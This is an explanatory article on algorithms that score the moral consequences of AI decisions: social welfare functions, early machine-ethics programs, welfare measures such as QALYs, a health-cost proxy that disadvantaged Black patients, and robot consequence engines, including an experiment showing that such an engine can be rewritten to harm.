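# Algorithms that score the moral consequences of AI decisions and weigh social welfare

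## What these algorithms compute

Some artificial intelligence researchers propose that a system whose decisions affect people should score the moral consequences of each action it could take and use the scores to guide its choice. The idea draws on two fields. Machine ethics, which began around 2000, builds programs that weigh ethical considerations when they judge or choose actions. Welfare economics, which is much older, compares public policies by their effects on the welfare of the people who live under them.

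Most of these algorithms follow the same steps. The system lists its possible actions, works out whom each action would affect, and predicts how well each person would fare. It then combines the predictions into one number per action and chooses by comparing the numbers.

Take a health service with one mobile clinic and three sites where it could park. The choice affects three people, and a system has predicted how each would fare on a scale from 0 to 100:

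| Site | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 90 | 60 | 10 |
| Centre | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| South | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Each site is an *option*, an action the system can choose. *Welfare* is how well a person's life goes, or the number that represents it, so Chloe's welfare is 10 if the clinic goes North. Each row is a *welfare vector*, which lists the welfare of each affected person under one option. A *social welfare function* turns a welfare vector into one number so that the system can rank the options. An option's *score* is the number an algorithm gives it for its moral consequences.

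Option a leads to the welfare levels (w₁(a), …, wₙ(a)). In the simplest designs, its score is S(a) = W(w₁(a), …, wₙ(a)), where W is the social welfare function, and the system picks the option with the largest score. One possible W adds up the welfare levels, and another looks only at the lowest. In the table, Ana and Ben do best if the clinic goes North and Chloe does best if it goes South. No site is better than another for everybody, so choosing one requires W to trade Chloe's welfare against theirs.

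Economists have worked with such functions for most of a century. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) credits Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson with the general form, which is any mapping from people's utilities to a single number, and with the point that choosing a specific form requires a value judgment. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) divides the comparison of policies into three questions: what counts as social welfare, which actions are feasible, and what is known about their consequences. Values settle the first question, so epidemiology can't determine how to weigh Chloe against Ana. Circumstances settle the second, so an ethical theory can't determine whether the road to South is open. The state of science limits the answer to the third.

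*Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives control engineers the standard argument that a single number, computed from welfare alone, is enough to rank outcomes. The argument places three conditions on the ranking. First, if everyone does strictly better under x than under y, x ranks higher. Second, the ranking of x against y depends only on how people fare under those two outcomes, not on any third outcome. Third, the ranking is continuous, so a small error in the welfare figures cannot flip the decision between outcomes that are far apart in social terms. If these conditions hold, there are at least three outcomes, and the ranking rule works for any pattern of individual welfare, then a theorem guarantees that some continuous function of the welfare vector reproduces the whole ranking.

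A drawback of this result is that two options with the same welfare vector must tie, whatever else differs between them. For example, if the three people end up at (60, 50, 30), the score is the same whether a fair lottery or a bribe sent the clinic to Centre. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) applies this to an AI that governs and concludes that anything besides people's utilities, including the AI's own judgment, can at most break ties.

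In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) apply social welfare functions to AI systems in general. One limit they identify is that the approach tends to leave out considerations of duty. A designer could enter a breach of duty as a negative number, but it is hard to say how large that number should be. They also worry that a social welfare function assumes society can rank every pair of choices, when people disagree about many of them. Their fallback is a partial ranking, which holds the system to the comparisons on which people broadly agree and offers no guidance on the rest.

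### Jeremy and its successors

Jeremy was one of the earliest programs to add up the consequences of actions. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes it as an implementation of hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the available one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally. The program is named after Jeremy Bentham, who thought of ethics as "moral arithmetic".

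In its full form the arithmetic takes three numbers per person: the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure (from 2 down to −2), how long it lasts (say, in days) and how probable it is. The algorithm multiplies the three, then adds across people. Here are two actions that affect Ana and Ben:

| | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 2 × 3 × 0.8 = 4.8 | −1 × 2 × 0.5 = −1.0 | 3.8 |
| Action 2 | 1 × 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 | 1 × 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | 4.5 |

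Action 2 wins because of its total, not because it spares Ben. An action that gave Ana 5.5 and Ben −1.0 would also total 4.5, so the theory would count it as equally correct. The result is also sensitive to the inputs. If the chance of Ben's displeasure under Action 1 were 0.1 instead of 0.5, Action 1 would total 4.6 and win.

Jeremy, the program that Anderson and colleagues built, is coarser than this. The user picks one of five levels of pleasure, which Jeremy converts to 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2, and one of three levels of likelihood, which it converts to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It leaves out duration, so an hour of misery counts the same as a year of it. If "very likely" (0.8) replaces the example's 0.9, Action 1 scores 1.1 and Action 2 scores 1.6, so Action 2 still scores higher even though Jeremy uses less information.

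Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, date Jeremy to 2004. Of the 49 papers in their survey, they class nine, including Jeremy's, as purely consequentialist, meaning that the system judges actions only by their results. They name three practical difficulties for such systems: identifying the consequences, putting numbers on them, and computing the answer in reasonable time. Jeremy is small enough that computing time isn't a problem, but its user has to identify the consequences and put numbers on them. It therefore shows that a machine can do the arithmetic, but leaves open where good inputs would come from.

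Its makers dropped it for a different reason. They wanted a theory to be consistent, complete, practical and in agreement with the intuitions of expert ethicists, and they thought this one conflicted with those intuitions. Adding up pleasure can justify killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. They turned instead to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who listed seven duties, such as keeping promises and making amends, each of which a stronger duty can override. Ross lists avoiding harm separately from doing good and ranks it as the stronger duty, so his theory forbids the killing. But he didn't supply a procedure for cases where the duties conflict.

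MedEthEx, their next program, learns one for a single kind of medical dilemma. A competent adult refuses treatment, and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each action gets a number for how far it satisfies or violates each of three duties: to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. In one case the patient refuses, on long-standing religious grounds, an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure a probably fatal infection. The ethicists' answer is to accept the refusal. Accepting scores −2 for avoiding harm and +2 for autonomy, while trying again scores +2 and −1. Adding up just those two duties gives 0 for accepting and 1 for trying again, which favors trying again, contrary to the ethicists' answer.

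A heavier weight on autonomy would correct that one case, but Anderson and colleagues concluded that fixed weights could not express how the duties relate across cases. They instead used inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules consistent with a set of examples, and trained the program on four of the 18 possible cases. The resulting rule covered the other 14. The test was small and limited to one type of dilemma, and its right answers came from two bioethicists' published views and the team's own ethicist. MedEthEx only determines whether one action in a pair supersedes the other, and produces no total. In a later interview, *Towards Moral Machines* (2021), Susan Leigh Anderson still defended the underlying view that every relevant duty counts and none is absolute.

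### From a score to a decision

A program can compute a score without determining what anyone should do with it. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, separate three stages that Jeremy combines. *Evaluation* finds the morally relevant features of each option and assigns the option a moral standing, which may be a number. *Assessment* sorts the options into permissible and impermissible. *Decision* selects one of the permissible options, possibly on ordinary grounds like efficiency, and carries it out.

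Baum and Slavkovik's running example is a content moderation system that must decide whether to censor a famous war photograph of a naked child. Suppose the evaluation gives censoring 3 "moral points" and leaving the picture up 4. If the assessment permits anything with a positive score, both options are permissible and the system ranks leaving it up higher. If the assessment requires at least 4 points, only leaving it up is permissible. Baum and Slavkovik also describe a version that uses plus and minus marks instead of points. Censoring protects children but suppresses history, while leaving the picture up serves history and public access but harms the child's dignity. With the same evaluation, a rule that requires two plus marks permits only leaving it up, and a rule that rejects any option with a minus mark permits neither. The system then needs a fallback, such as picking the least bad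 option or asking a human. Jeremy involves no choice of assessment rule, because the right action is by definition the one with the highest total.

Baum and Slavkovik also distinguish three kinds of aggregation, and the terms are easy to mix up.

*Value aggregation* combines morally relevant values into an overall value. The values may be of different kinds, such as privacy and truth, or they may be the welfare of different people, as when an algorithm adds up Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's welfare.

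*Uncertainty aggregation* combines evaluations across the situations the system might be in and the moral theories that might be correct. The formula defines the value of option a as the sum of Pr(c, v) × v(a, c) over all pairs of situation c and theory v. Here v(a, c) is the value that theory v assigns to option a in situation c, and Pr(c, v) is the probability that the system is in situation c and theory v is correct.

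*Social aggregation* combines people's judgments or preferences about what to do. For example, a system might have Ana, Ben and Chloe each rank the three sites, then count the rankings. Rankings don't measure how much each person stands to gain or lose, and someone with nothing at stake can submit one too.

Baum and Slavkovik argue that social aggregation only moves the problem of picking a moral theory, which some alignment researchers hope it will let them avoid. Somebody must still decide who gets a say, how to collect the answers and which procedure combines them. Their argument seems right, but their own definitions are not neutral either. Under their definition of value aggregation, adding a morally positive value must raise the result. If a 2 is added to values of 4 and 6, the sum rises from 10 to 12, but the average falls from 5 to 4 and the minimum from 4 to 2. So a condition they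 describe as minimal and widely accepted allows the sum but excludes two of its main rivals. This matters only when options differ in how many people or values they involve. With a fixed list of people, as in the clinic case, the condition requires only that raising one person's welfare never lowers the result, and all three rules meet it.

### Where the score sits

The same score serves different purposes depending on where a designer uses it. In a *planner*, it selects the system's next action. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) notes that planning research in machine ethics often takes a utilitarian approach, maximising expected utility. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes the "consequence engine" in some robots as a separate component that simulates the outcomes of possible actions and selects the most ethical action.

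An *adviser* gives its score to a person, who can ignore it. Jeremy and MedEthEx both work this way. Anderson and colleagues started with advisers because an adviser can cover a narrow set of cases, people can supply the facts that a machine would struggle to gather, and the user still makes the hard decisions. They also expected the public to accept advisers more readily.

An *allocation rule* uses the score to divide something up. In Hall and colleagues' example, a local power grid cannot accept all the electricity its members could generate, so the operator has to cut some of them back. Suppose one household can supply 6 kilowatts and another 4, but the line can take only 6 in total. Minimising the total cut allows any split that fills the line. Minimising the largest single cut takes 2 from each household, leaving them supplying 4 and 2. A third rule, which engineers call proportional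 fairness, maximises the sum of the logarithms of what each supplies, leaving them at 3 and 3. Hall and colleagues match each rule to a different social welfare function. An operator who adopts a rule therefore takes a position on whose losses matter, and may not notice doing so. Hall and colleagues want designers to report the function and its settings in the specification for this reason.

Finally, the score can serve as a *training reward*. *MoralReason* (2025) used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions, to push a language model towards the choices a given moral theory would favour. Over 150 training steps, the model's choices shifted towards the target theory when that was utilitarianism or deontology (duty-based ethics), including on cases unlike those in training. Training towards virtue ethics had little effect, apparently because the model already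 leaned that way. Because the reward is used only during training, it doesn't provide scores that people can inspect at every decision, as a planner does.

Much language model training rewards the model according to which of two answers people prefer, without an explicit welfare score, but an analyst can still score the trained model's effect on welfare. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) measures each person's welfare as the utility they get from a deployed model's choices, compared with picking between the two options at random, then takes a weighted sum over everyone. In welfare economics, as *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) explains, the weights come from a "social planner", a real or imagined body that represents society's preferences and may give more weight to people on low incomes.

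## Deciding whose welfare counts and how to measure it

Before a system adds anything up, its designer has to decide whom to include in the welfare vector and what the entries should measure. A designer can easily make both choices by accident. If a company builds a system from its own customer records, the vector will include only its customers, even if nobody at the company decided that other people don't count.

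### Who gets an entry

Leaving someone out of a sum has the same effect as giving that person's welfare a weight of zero. In the clinic example, the *utilitarian sum*, which adds everyone's welfare with equal weight, is 160 for North, 140 for Centre and 120 for South. If the system has no data on Ana, the totals become 70, 80 and 80, and North drops from first to last. If it has no data on Chloe, North still has the highest sum, but the result changes under *maximin*, the rule that ranks options by the welfare of the worst-off person. The top option moves from South, where the lowest figure is 40, to North, where the lowest remaining figure is Ben's 60.

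Counting more people isn't automatically safer. If a fourth person's welfare would be 5 wherever the clinic parks, adding that person doesn't change how the sites rank by total welfare, but under maximin all three sites now tie at 5.

Designers most often leave out bystanders. *How do you quantify morality?* (2016), on the blog mathbabe, describes a Michigan system for detecting unemployment insurance fraud that falsely accused more than 20,000 people, and argues that the program undercounted the harm of a false accusation. It also discusses a Los Angeles tool for finding abused children, whose designer has to weigh taking a child from a safe home against leaving a child in an abusive one. If the first harm is 1, the second is k, and the probability of abuse is p, removal does less expected harm when p is above 1/(1 + k). With k = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with k = 9 it is 10%. Ignoring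 the second harm sets k to zero, so the system removes no children, while ignoring the first sets k to infinity, so it removes every child under the slightest suspicion.

Readers of the post proposed counting more people. One suggested the city's other residents, who feel distress when they hear of abuse. Another suggested a child in real danger who waits longer because caseworkers are busy at a safe home. Omitting that child looks more serious, because the child's welfare could differ enormously between the options.

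One argument for counting the welfare of only a few parties is that people expect a doctor to put the patient in the room first and may expect the same of a medical system. Another is that each extra party requires another uncertain prediction, which can add error. The argument for counting more parties is that an injury matters just as much when the injured person isn't a customer.

Future people can't answer surveys or complain, so systems tend to leave them out. Economists often include them at a discount. A rate of 3% a year gives welfare a century from now about one nineteenth of the weight of welfare today. Some discounting makes sense if the prediction might be wrong or the people might never exist, but discounting suffering only because it happens later is much harder to defend.

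The difficulty with animals is deciding how much weight to give their welfare. If a hen's welfare counts for a thousandth of a person's, a farm with 100,000 hens counts for as much as 100 people. Few people who accept that hens feel pain would defend a weight of zero, but people have no agreed way to choose between 0.01 and 0.0001, and that choice could decide the result.

Deciding whether to count AI systems is even harder. Nobody knows whether any of them has welfare, and their own reports are weak evidence because training shapes what they say. Counting each running copy separately means that whoever runs the most copies can skew the score, but leaving AI systems out could ignore a very large population if they do have welfare.

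In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Caspar Oesterheld argues against drawing any sharp line between creatures that count morally and those that don't. Philosophers have proposed criteria such as the ability to suffer, self-consciousness and personhood, but none of these has a rigorous definition. Each also separates nearly identical creatures that fall on opposite sides of the line and treats all creatures on the same side as equals, however different they are. Oesterheld prefers a continuous scale, on which humans have stronger preferences than mice and mice have stronger preferences than bacteria. This avoids the sudden jump but requires a number for the strength of each creature's preferences, and the essay doesn't say how to find it.

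### Options that change who exists

Some options change how many people there will be, or which ones. Funding fertility treatment does this, and so does climate policy over a long enough period. The welfare vectors then differ in length, and the usual rules for handling that disagree:

- *Total welfare* adds up everyone's welfare, Σwᵢ.
- *Average welfare* divides that total by the number of people.
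- *Critical-level welfare* subtracts a fixed amount c from each person's welfare before adding, Σ(wᵢ − c). An extra life raises the score only if its welfare is above c.

In the table, 0 stands for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and c is 25.

| Option | Who exists | Total | Average | Critical-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 80 | 800 | 80 | 550 |
| B | The same 10 at 80, plus 10 at 35 | 1,150 | 57.5 | 650 |
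| C | 100 people at 12 | 1,200 | 12 | −1,300 |

C scores highest on total welfare, A on average welfare and B on critical-level welfare. Baum and Slavkovik's minimal condition excludes average and critical-level welfare. It excludes critical-level welfare because adding a good life with welfare below the critical level c lowers the score.

Under total welfare, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living ranks above A, however good life is in A. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Average welfare avoids it but ranks A above B, although the ten extra people in B have decent lives and nobody else is worse off. It can even favour adding people who suffer. If the only person alive is at −50, adding a second at −40 raises the average to −45. Critical-level welfare can rank adding one person who suffers above adding several people with positive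 welfare. With c at 25, adding ten people at 20 lowers the score by 50, while adding one person at −20 lowers it by 45.

Another approach counts only people who will exist whatever the system does. A and B then tie, which many people find sensible, but it also ignores the misery of anyone whose existence depends on the choice. Philosophers have proved that no ranking of populations can meet all of a few conditions that each look hard to reject, so a designer has to accept at least one unwelcome result.

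The zero point matters here, although it didn't for the clinic. Taking 5 off everyone's welfare leaves the three clinic sites in the same order, but doing the same in the table changes the totals to 750, 1,050 and 700, and C falls from first to last. So a system that compares populations of different sizes needs information about which lives are worth living, which most measures of welfare don't provide.

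### Pleasure, preferences and objective goods

Suppose a chatbot can either tell Ana that her treatment is failing or comfort her with a lie she will never discover. The lie scores higher if welfare is pleasure, but if welfare is the satisfaction of preferences and Ana wants to know, the truth scores higher even though it makes her miserable. A third view is that welfare consists of objective goods such as health, friendship and knowledge, so the truth gives her more of one good, knowledge, whether or not she wants it.

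Jeremy adds up pleasure. This measure has the advantage of applying to infants and many animals, which have feelings but no considered views about their lives. The usual objection is that people, like Ana, care about more than how things feel. In the Reducing Suffering essay, Oesterheld raises a technical objection, that pleasure seems impossible to define for an arbitrary agent without relying on the agent's preferences.

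The essay favours preferences partly because a powerful machine that follows one principle to the letter might do something horrible, such as killing people for their organs. Oesterheld argues that a system that satisfies preferences won't do this if nobody wants it. This works when people are close to unanimous, but if most people want something that would ruin the lives of a few, their preferences could outweigh those of the victims. People also want things because of false beliefs or addiction, and those who have been poor for a long time may want very little. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* raises the question of how to assess the strength of a preference, and notes a tension between weighting the sides in a disagreement by power and by numbers.

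Measuring welfare by a list of objective goods keeps low expectations from distorting the result, because poor health counts against someone's welfare even if they have got used to it. But somebody has to choose and weight the goods, and people with different priorities may reasonably object.

### Oesterheld's formal proposal

All these accounts assume that someone has already picked out the individuals whose lives count. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tries to do without that assumption. Standard formulas add up the utilities of a given set of agents, but a physical world contains only arrangements of matter. A complete theory would have to work out from those arrangements which parts are agents and what they want.

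Oesterheld's model world is a cellular automaton. It consists of cells, each in one of a finite number of states, and a rule that determines the next state of the whole world from the current one. A *structure* is any pattern on a finite set of cells at time step i. A *history*, h, is the full sequence of world states, and a possible goal is a utility function u that gives every history a number. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that a structure, str, has the goal u:

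P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) × P(u) / P(str@i)

P(str@i | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have picked this structure. P(u) is the prior plausibility of the goal, which is higher for goals that take fewer symbols to describe. A structure therefore has a goal to the extent that it promotes that goal unusually well and the goal isn't contrived. For example, entropy rises almost everywhere whether or not a particular object is present, so the rise is poor evidence that increasing entropy is the object's goal.

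In a simplified example with invented numbers, the only two possible goals are warmth, with a prior probability of 0.2, and indifference, with 0.8. A chooser who wants warmth picks a thermostat with probability 0.3, and an indifferent chooser picks it with probability 0.01. The probability that the thermostat "wants" warmth is then 0.06/(0.06 + 0.008), or about 0.88. If the two probabilities for a rock are 0.001 and 0.01, the probability that it "wants" warmth is about 0.02.

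A structure's welfare is its expected utility over all possible goals, U = Σ P(u | str@i) × u(h). If a warm history scores 10 under the warmth goal and every history scores 0 under indifference, the thermostat's welfare is about 8.8 and the rock's is about 0.24. The overall score is a version of total welfare, summed over every structure at every time step. It covers every agent that ever exists, including animals and AI systems, without requiring a list of them.

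But 37 rocks would outweigh the thermostat. Oesterheld raises the general worry that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison between histories. niplav (2023) makes a related objection to preference utilitarianism as a whole, that it's unclear which physical structures have preferences or where in the world those preferences are. Oesterheld's formula addresses this by allowing that every structure may have preferences to some degree, but that makes the problem of trivial agents worse.

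Nobody can run the formula, so nobody can check how bad the problem is. The suggested prior, which comes from Ray Solomonoff's work on simplicity, is incomputable. The sums run over all structures, times and possible goals, and they can diverge or give different values depending on the order of addition. Oesterheld partly addresses this by comparing two histories term by term instead of computing a total for each. Applying the formula to the real world would also require complete information about every particle and a translation of the theory into actual physics. The probability that a rational chooser would pick a given structure depends on what rational choice is, which decision theorists still dispute. The proposal also sets aside the problem of putting different agents on one scale. It does make explicit how much the phrase "add up everyone's welfare" leaves undefined.

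### Measures in use

Practical systems rely on measures that someone can collect, such as the *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY) used by health economists. Each year of life is weighted by the person's health. Full health has a weight of 1, being dead has a weight of 0, and states that people consider worse than death have negative weights. Patients describe their health on a questionnaire covering topics such as mobility and pain. The weights usually come from members of the public, who might be asked how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in a given state. If they answer seven, the state gets a weight of 0.7. A treatment that moves someone from 0.5 to 0.7 for ten years yields 2 QALYs.

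Disability advocates object that quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) assign less value to saving a disabled person's life. Ten extra years count as 10 QALYs for a person in full health but 6 for a person whose condition has a weight of 0.6. In the United States, the Affordable Care Act bars Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, from using QALYs as a threshold for coverage. People also disagree about who should supply the weights, because those who live with a condition often rate it as less bad than those who only imagine it.

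The *WELLBY*, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, covers more than health. It is one point on a 0-to-10 scale, for one person, for one year, based on surveys that ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. Raising 100 people from 6 to 6.5 for two years yields 100 WELLBYs. The UK Treasury's 2021 guidance valued one WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices. Adding up WELLBYs requires the step from 2 to 3 to be the same size as the step from 8 to 9, which critics doubt. People also adapt to bad circumstances and report satisfaction with them. The survey doesn't establish which score corresponds to a life that is neither good nor bad, so WELLBYs alone can't settle a choice like the one between A, B and C.

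The common measure of harm in accidents is the Abbreviated Injury Scale, on which trained coders use medical records to grade each injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (currently untreatable). The grades only rank injuries, so adding them up is a mistake. US transport officials have valued preventing a level 1 injury at 0.003 times the value of preventing a death, and a level 3 injury at 0.105 times. On those figures, one level 3 injury is as bad as 35 level 1 injuries, whereas adding grades would make it as bad as three. The scale mainly tracks the threat to life, so it can understate injuries that leave someone in lasting pain. Some software for automated cars estimates harm less directly, from the energy of the collision.

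A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for welfare. Machine learning uses proxies routinely, often without comment. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* points out that training a model for accuracy amounts to maximising a social welfare function in which each person's utility is 1 if the prediction about them is correct and 0 if wrong. In its example, a school uses a model to pick students for extra help with an exam. The model predicts whether the help will work, but not how much each student would gain from passing.

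### How a proxy for health failed

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues' *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (*Science*, 2019) describes the best-documented failure of a proxy. US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. The algorithm in this study predicted the cost of each patient's care in the coming year and treated the prediction as a measure of need.

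Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with their medical records and insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored at or above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. The researchers compared the health of Black and white patients who had the same score.

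At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than white patients, who had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score. The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups, but the health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions, so accurate cost predictions understated Black patients' needs. Likely causes of the lower spending include barriers to getting care and distrust of doctors. The algorithm didn't use race as an input, so removing race could not have fixed the problem.

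The study's best-known figure is that correcting the bias would raise the share of Black patients automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes that rise to training the algorithm on illness instead of cost, but the figure comes from a simulation. Obermeyer and colleagues took the healthiest white patients above the cutoff and replaced them with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. When they actually trained new models on different targets, the change was smaller:

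| What the model predicts | Black share of the top-scoring 3% | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Part of the gap probably arises because the simulation could use patients' actual health, which a model has to predict from the previous year's data. Still, switching the model's target from cost to health nearly doubled the share of Black patients, and the health model captured most of the costs that the cost model did. Doctors could overrule the scores, but this raised the share of Black patients only slightly, to 19.2% of those enrolled in practice from 18.3% in a simulation that drew patients at random within each score band.

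The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the algorithm's prediction target to a combination of health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. A count of conditions is still a proxy for how much patients would benefit from the programme. The study follows the health systems in assuming that the sickest patients would benefit most.

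Sometimes a designer has data only on the flawed proxy. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that using fewer inputs can then help. Suppose two people have the same arrest record but one lives in a heavily policed area. The person in that area has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer to build up the same record there, yet is more likely to be arrested again. Including the neighbourhood therefore improves predictions of arrest but can make predictions of crime worse. They tested the idea on a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They compared two models that predicted cost, one of which left out past spending and demographic details. At every programme size, using this simpler model to select patients enrolled more people who would go on to have at least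 three chronic diseases, and more Black patients.

Within days of the original study's publication, New York officials told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, to stop using it or show that it wasn't a problem, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). Government Technology reported the company's reply that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The model did predict cost well, but the researchers objected to using cost as its target.

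By May 2026, medical societies had since removed race as an explicit input from formulas for lung function, kidney function and cardiovascular risk, among others, according to *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026). These changes addressed a problem with the formulas' inputs, whereas the cost algorithm's problem was what it predicted.

Federal rules have a similar gap. A 2024 rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) requires health providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one (CustomsMobile, 2024). The duty would probably cover the cost algorithm, but only because it used age and sex as inputs. Predicting cost in place of need doesn't trigger the duty.

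Enforcement is also uncertain. Shortly before the compliance date of May 1, 2025, the American College of Radiology warned that shifting priorities and a reorganisation at HHS had made its intentions less clear. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity. The list of affected sections in the Federal Register (2026) doesn't include the one on decision tools, and HHS said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections on race, age and disability. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, nonetheless describes federal requirements as narrowing while health systems adopt AI faster than they build the means to detect inequity. Runquist therefore offers the executives who buy the tools an equity checklist to complete before purchase and sample clauses for vendor contracts.

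## Predicting the consequences of each option

To use a measure of welfare, a system must predict how each person would score on it under each option. Jeremy's user entered those predictions by hand. A machine that acts without a user has to make its own predictions, usually by simulation, as automated cars do when they predict collisions.

### A robot with a simulator inside it

Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory gave small wheeled robots a consequence engine, which simulates actions before the robot takes any of them. According to Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014), it goes through these steps every half second:

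1. It lists about 30 actions the robot could take next.
2. It simulates each one in a software model of the robot and its surroundings, covering about 70 cm of movement.
3. It evaluates what would happen to the robot and to anyone nearby.
4. It blocks the actions with bad results and leaves the robot's ordinary controller to choose among the rest.

Suppose a robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, score the outcomes from 0 (completely safe) to 10 (very dangerous):

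| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action with the lowest danger score for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into the person, because every other action lets them fall.

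The robot would also move ahead right if it minimised the sum of the two danger scores, which is 8 for that move and 10 for the next best actions. But if a collision scored 6 for each party, the total would be 12 and the robot would stand still. Under Winfield's rule it would still choose the collision, because the rule gives the robot's own safety no weight once the robot's choice affects the person's safety.

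The software on the robots in the experiments differed slightly from the rule. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) explains that it scored each action with a weighted sum of several factors, including progress towards the robot's goal, danger to the robot and danger to the humans. The team chose weights that reproduced the rule's behaviour.

Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) describes trials in which a second robot stood in for the human. It drove straight towards a virtual hole that it couldn't detect. In every run, the first robot left its route and intercepted the second, triggering its collision avoidance and turning it away from the hole.

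The team then added a second proxy human, so that two were in danger at about the same time. In 33 runs, the robot saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. It had time to save at least one, but it would sometimes start towards one, detect the other, change course and reach neither in time.

Winfield and colleagues attribute this to a lack of memory. The engine starts afresh at each cycle, so when two rescues look about equally good, a tiny change in position can reverse the choice. The simulation also covers so little movement that it probably leaves out what the robot loses by turning back. They consider making the robot stick to its first decision and call that "just as bad". It looks better on the numbers from this trial, because the robot would presumably have saved someone in most of the 14 failed runs, although it would have given up the 3 double rescues if it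 never turned to the second human.

Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the engine in a five-by-five grid world small enough for software to check every possible sequence of events. They proved that a human doesn't fall into the hole if the robot detects the danger and has a safe path to the human. They couldn't prove that no human ever falls in, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the human. A proof like this covers the choice the engine makes, given its predictions, but can't show that a simulator's predictions hold outside the grid.

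### Changing one line of code

An engine that can predict which actions will help someone can also predict which will hurt them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, tested this with two humanoid robots, one playing a human and the other its assistant. The "human" walks towards one of two buttons without knowing which is correct, but the assistant knows. The assistant can stay still, walk to either button or point at either one. It predicts where both robots would end up under each of these five actions, assuming that the human goes to whichever button it points at.

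The desirability of an outcome for each robot depends on d, its final distance in metres from the wrong button:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

A robot standing on the wrong button gets about 0.08, and one a metre away gets almost 1. The last step combines the two robots' values into a score, and Vanderelst and Winfield wrote three versions of it:

| Version | Score | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
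| Ethical | q for the human | Points to the correct button if the human is heading for the wrong one |
| Egoistic | q for itself | Goes to the correct button, whatever the human does |
| Aggressive | −q for the human | Points to the wrong button if the human is heading for the correct one |

The rest of the code is the same in all three. The experiment repeated each case only a few times, but the result hardly depends on sample size. Any design that keeps prediction separate from evaluation lets somebody swap the evaluation, and better predictions make the harmful version more effective. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots authenticate their ethical rules with a secure server, but doubted this would stop a determined designer or hacker. They concluded that preventing misuse is beyond the scope of engineering and requires governance backed by legislation.

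### Why exact prediction is out of reach

Winfield's robot could check all its options because it had about 30 and looked one short move ahead. In Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, the analysis starts from an even easier case, in which an oracle gives the exact value of anything the agent might do. To choose a single action, the agent consults the oracle once per action. If it can combine actions, and a combination can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts, it has to check every combination. If the order also matters, it has to check every ordering:

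| Available actions | Checks for one action | Checks for any combination | Checks if order matters |
|---|---|---|---|
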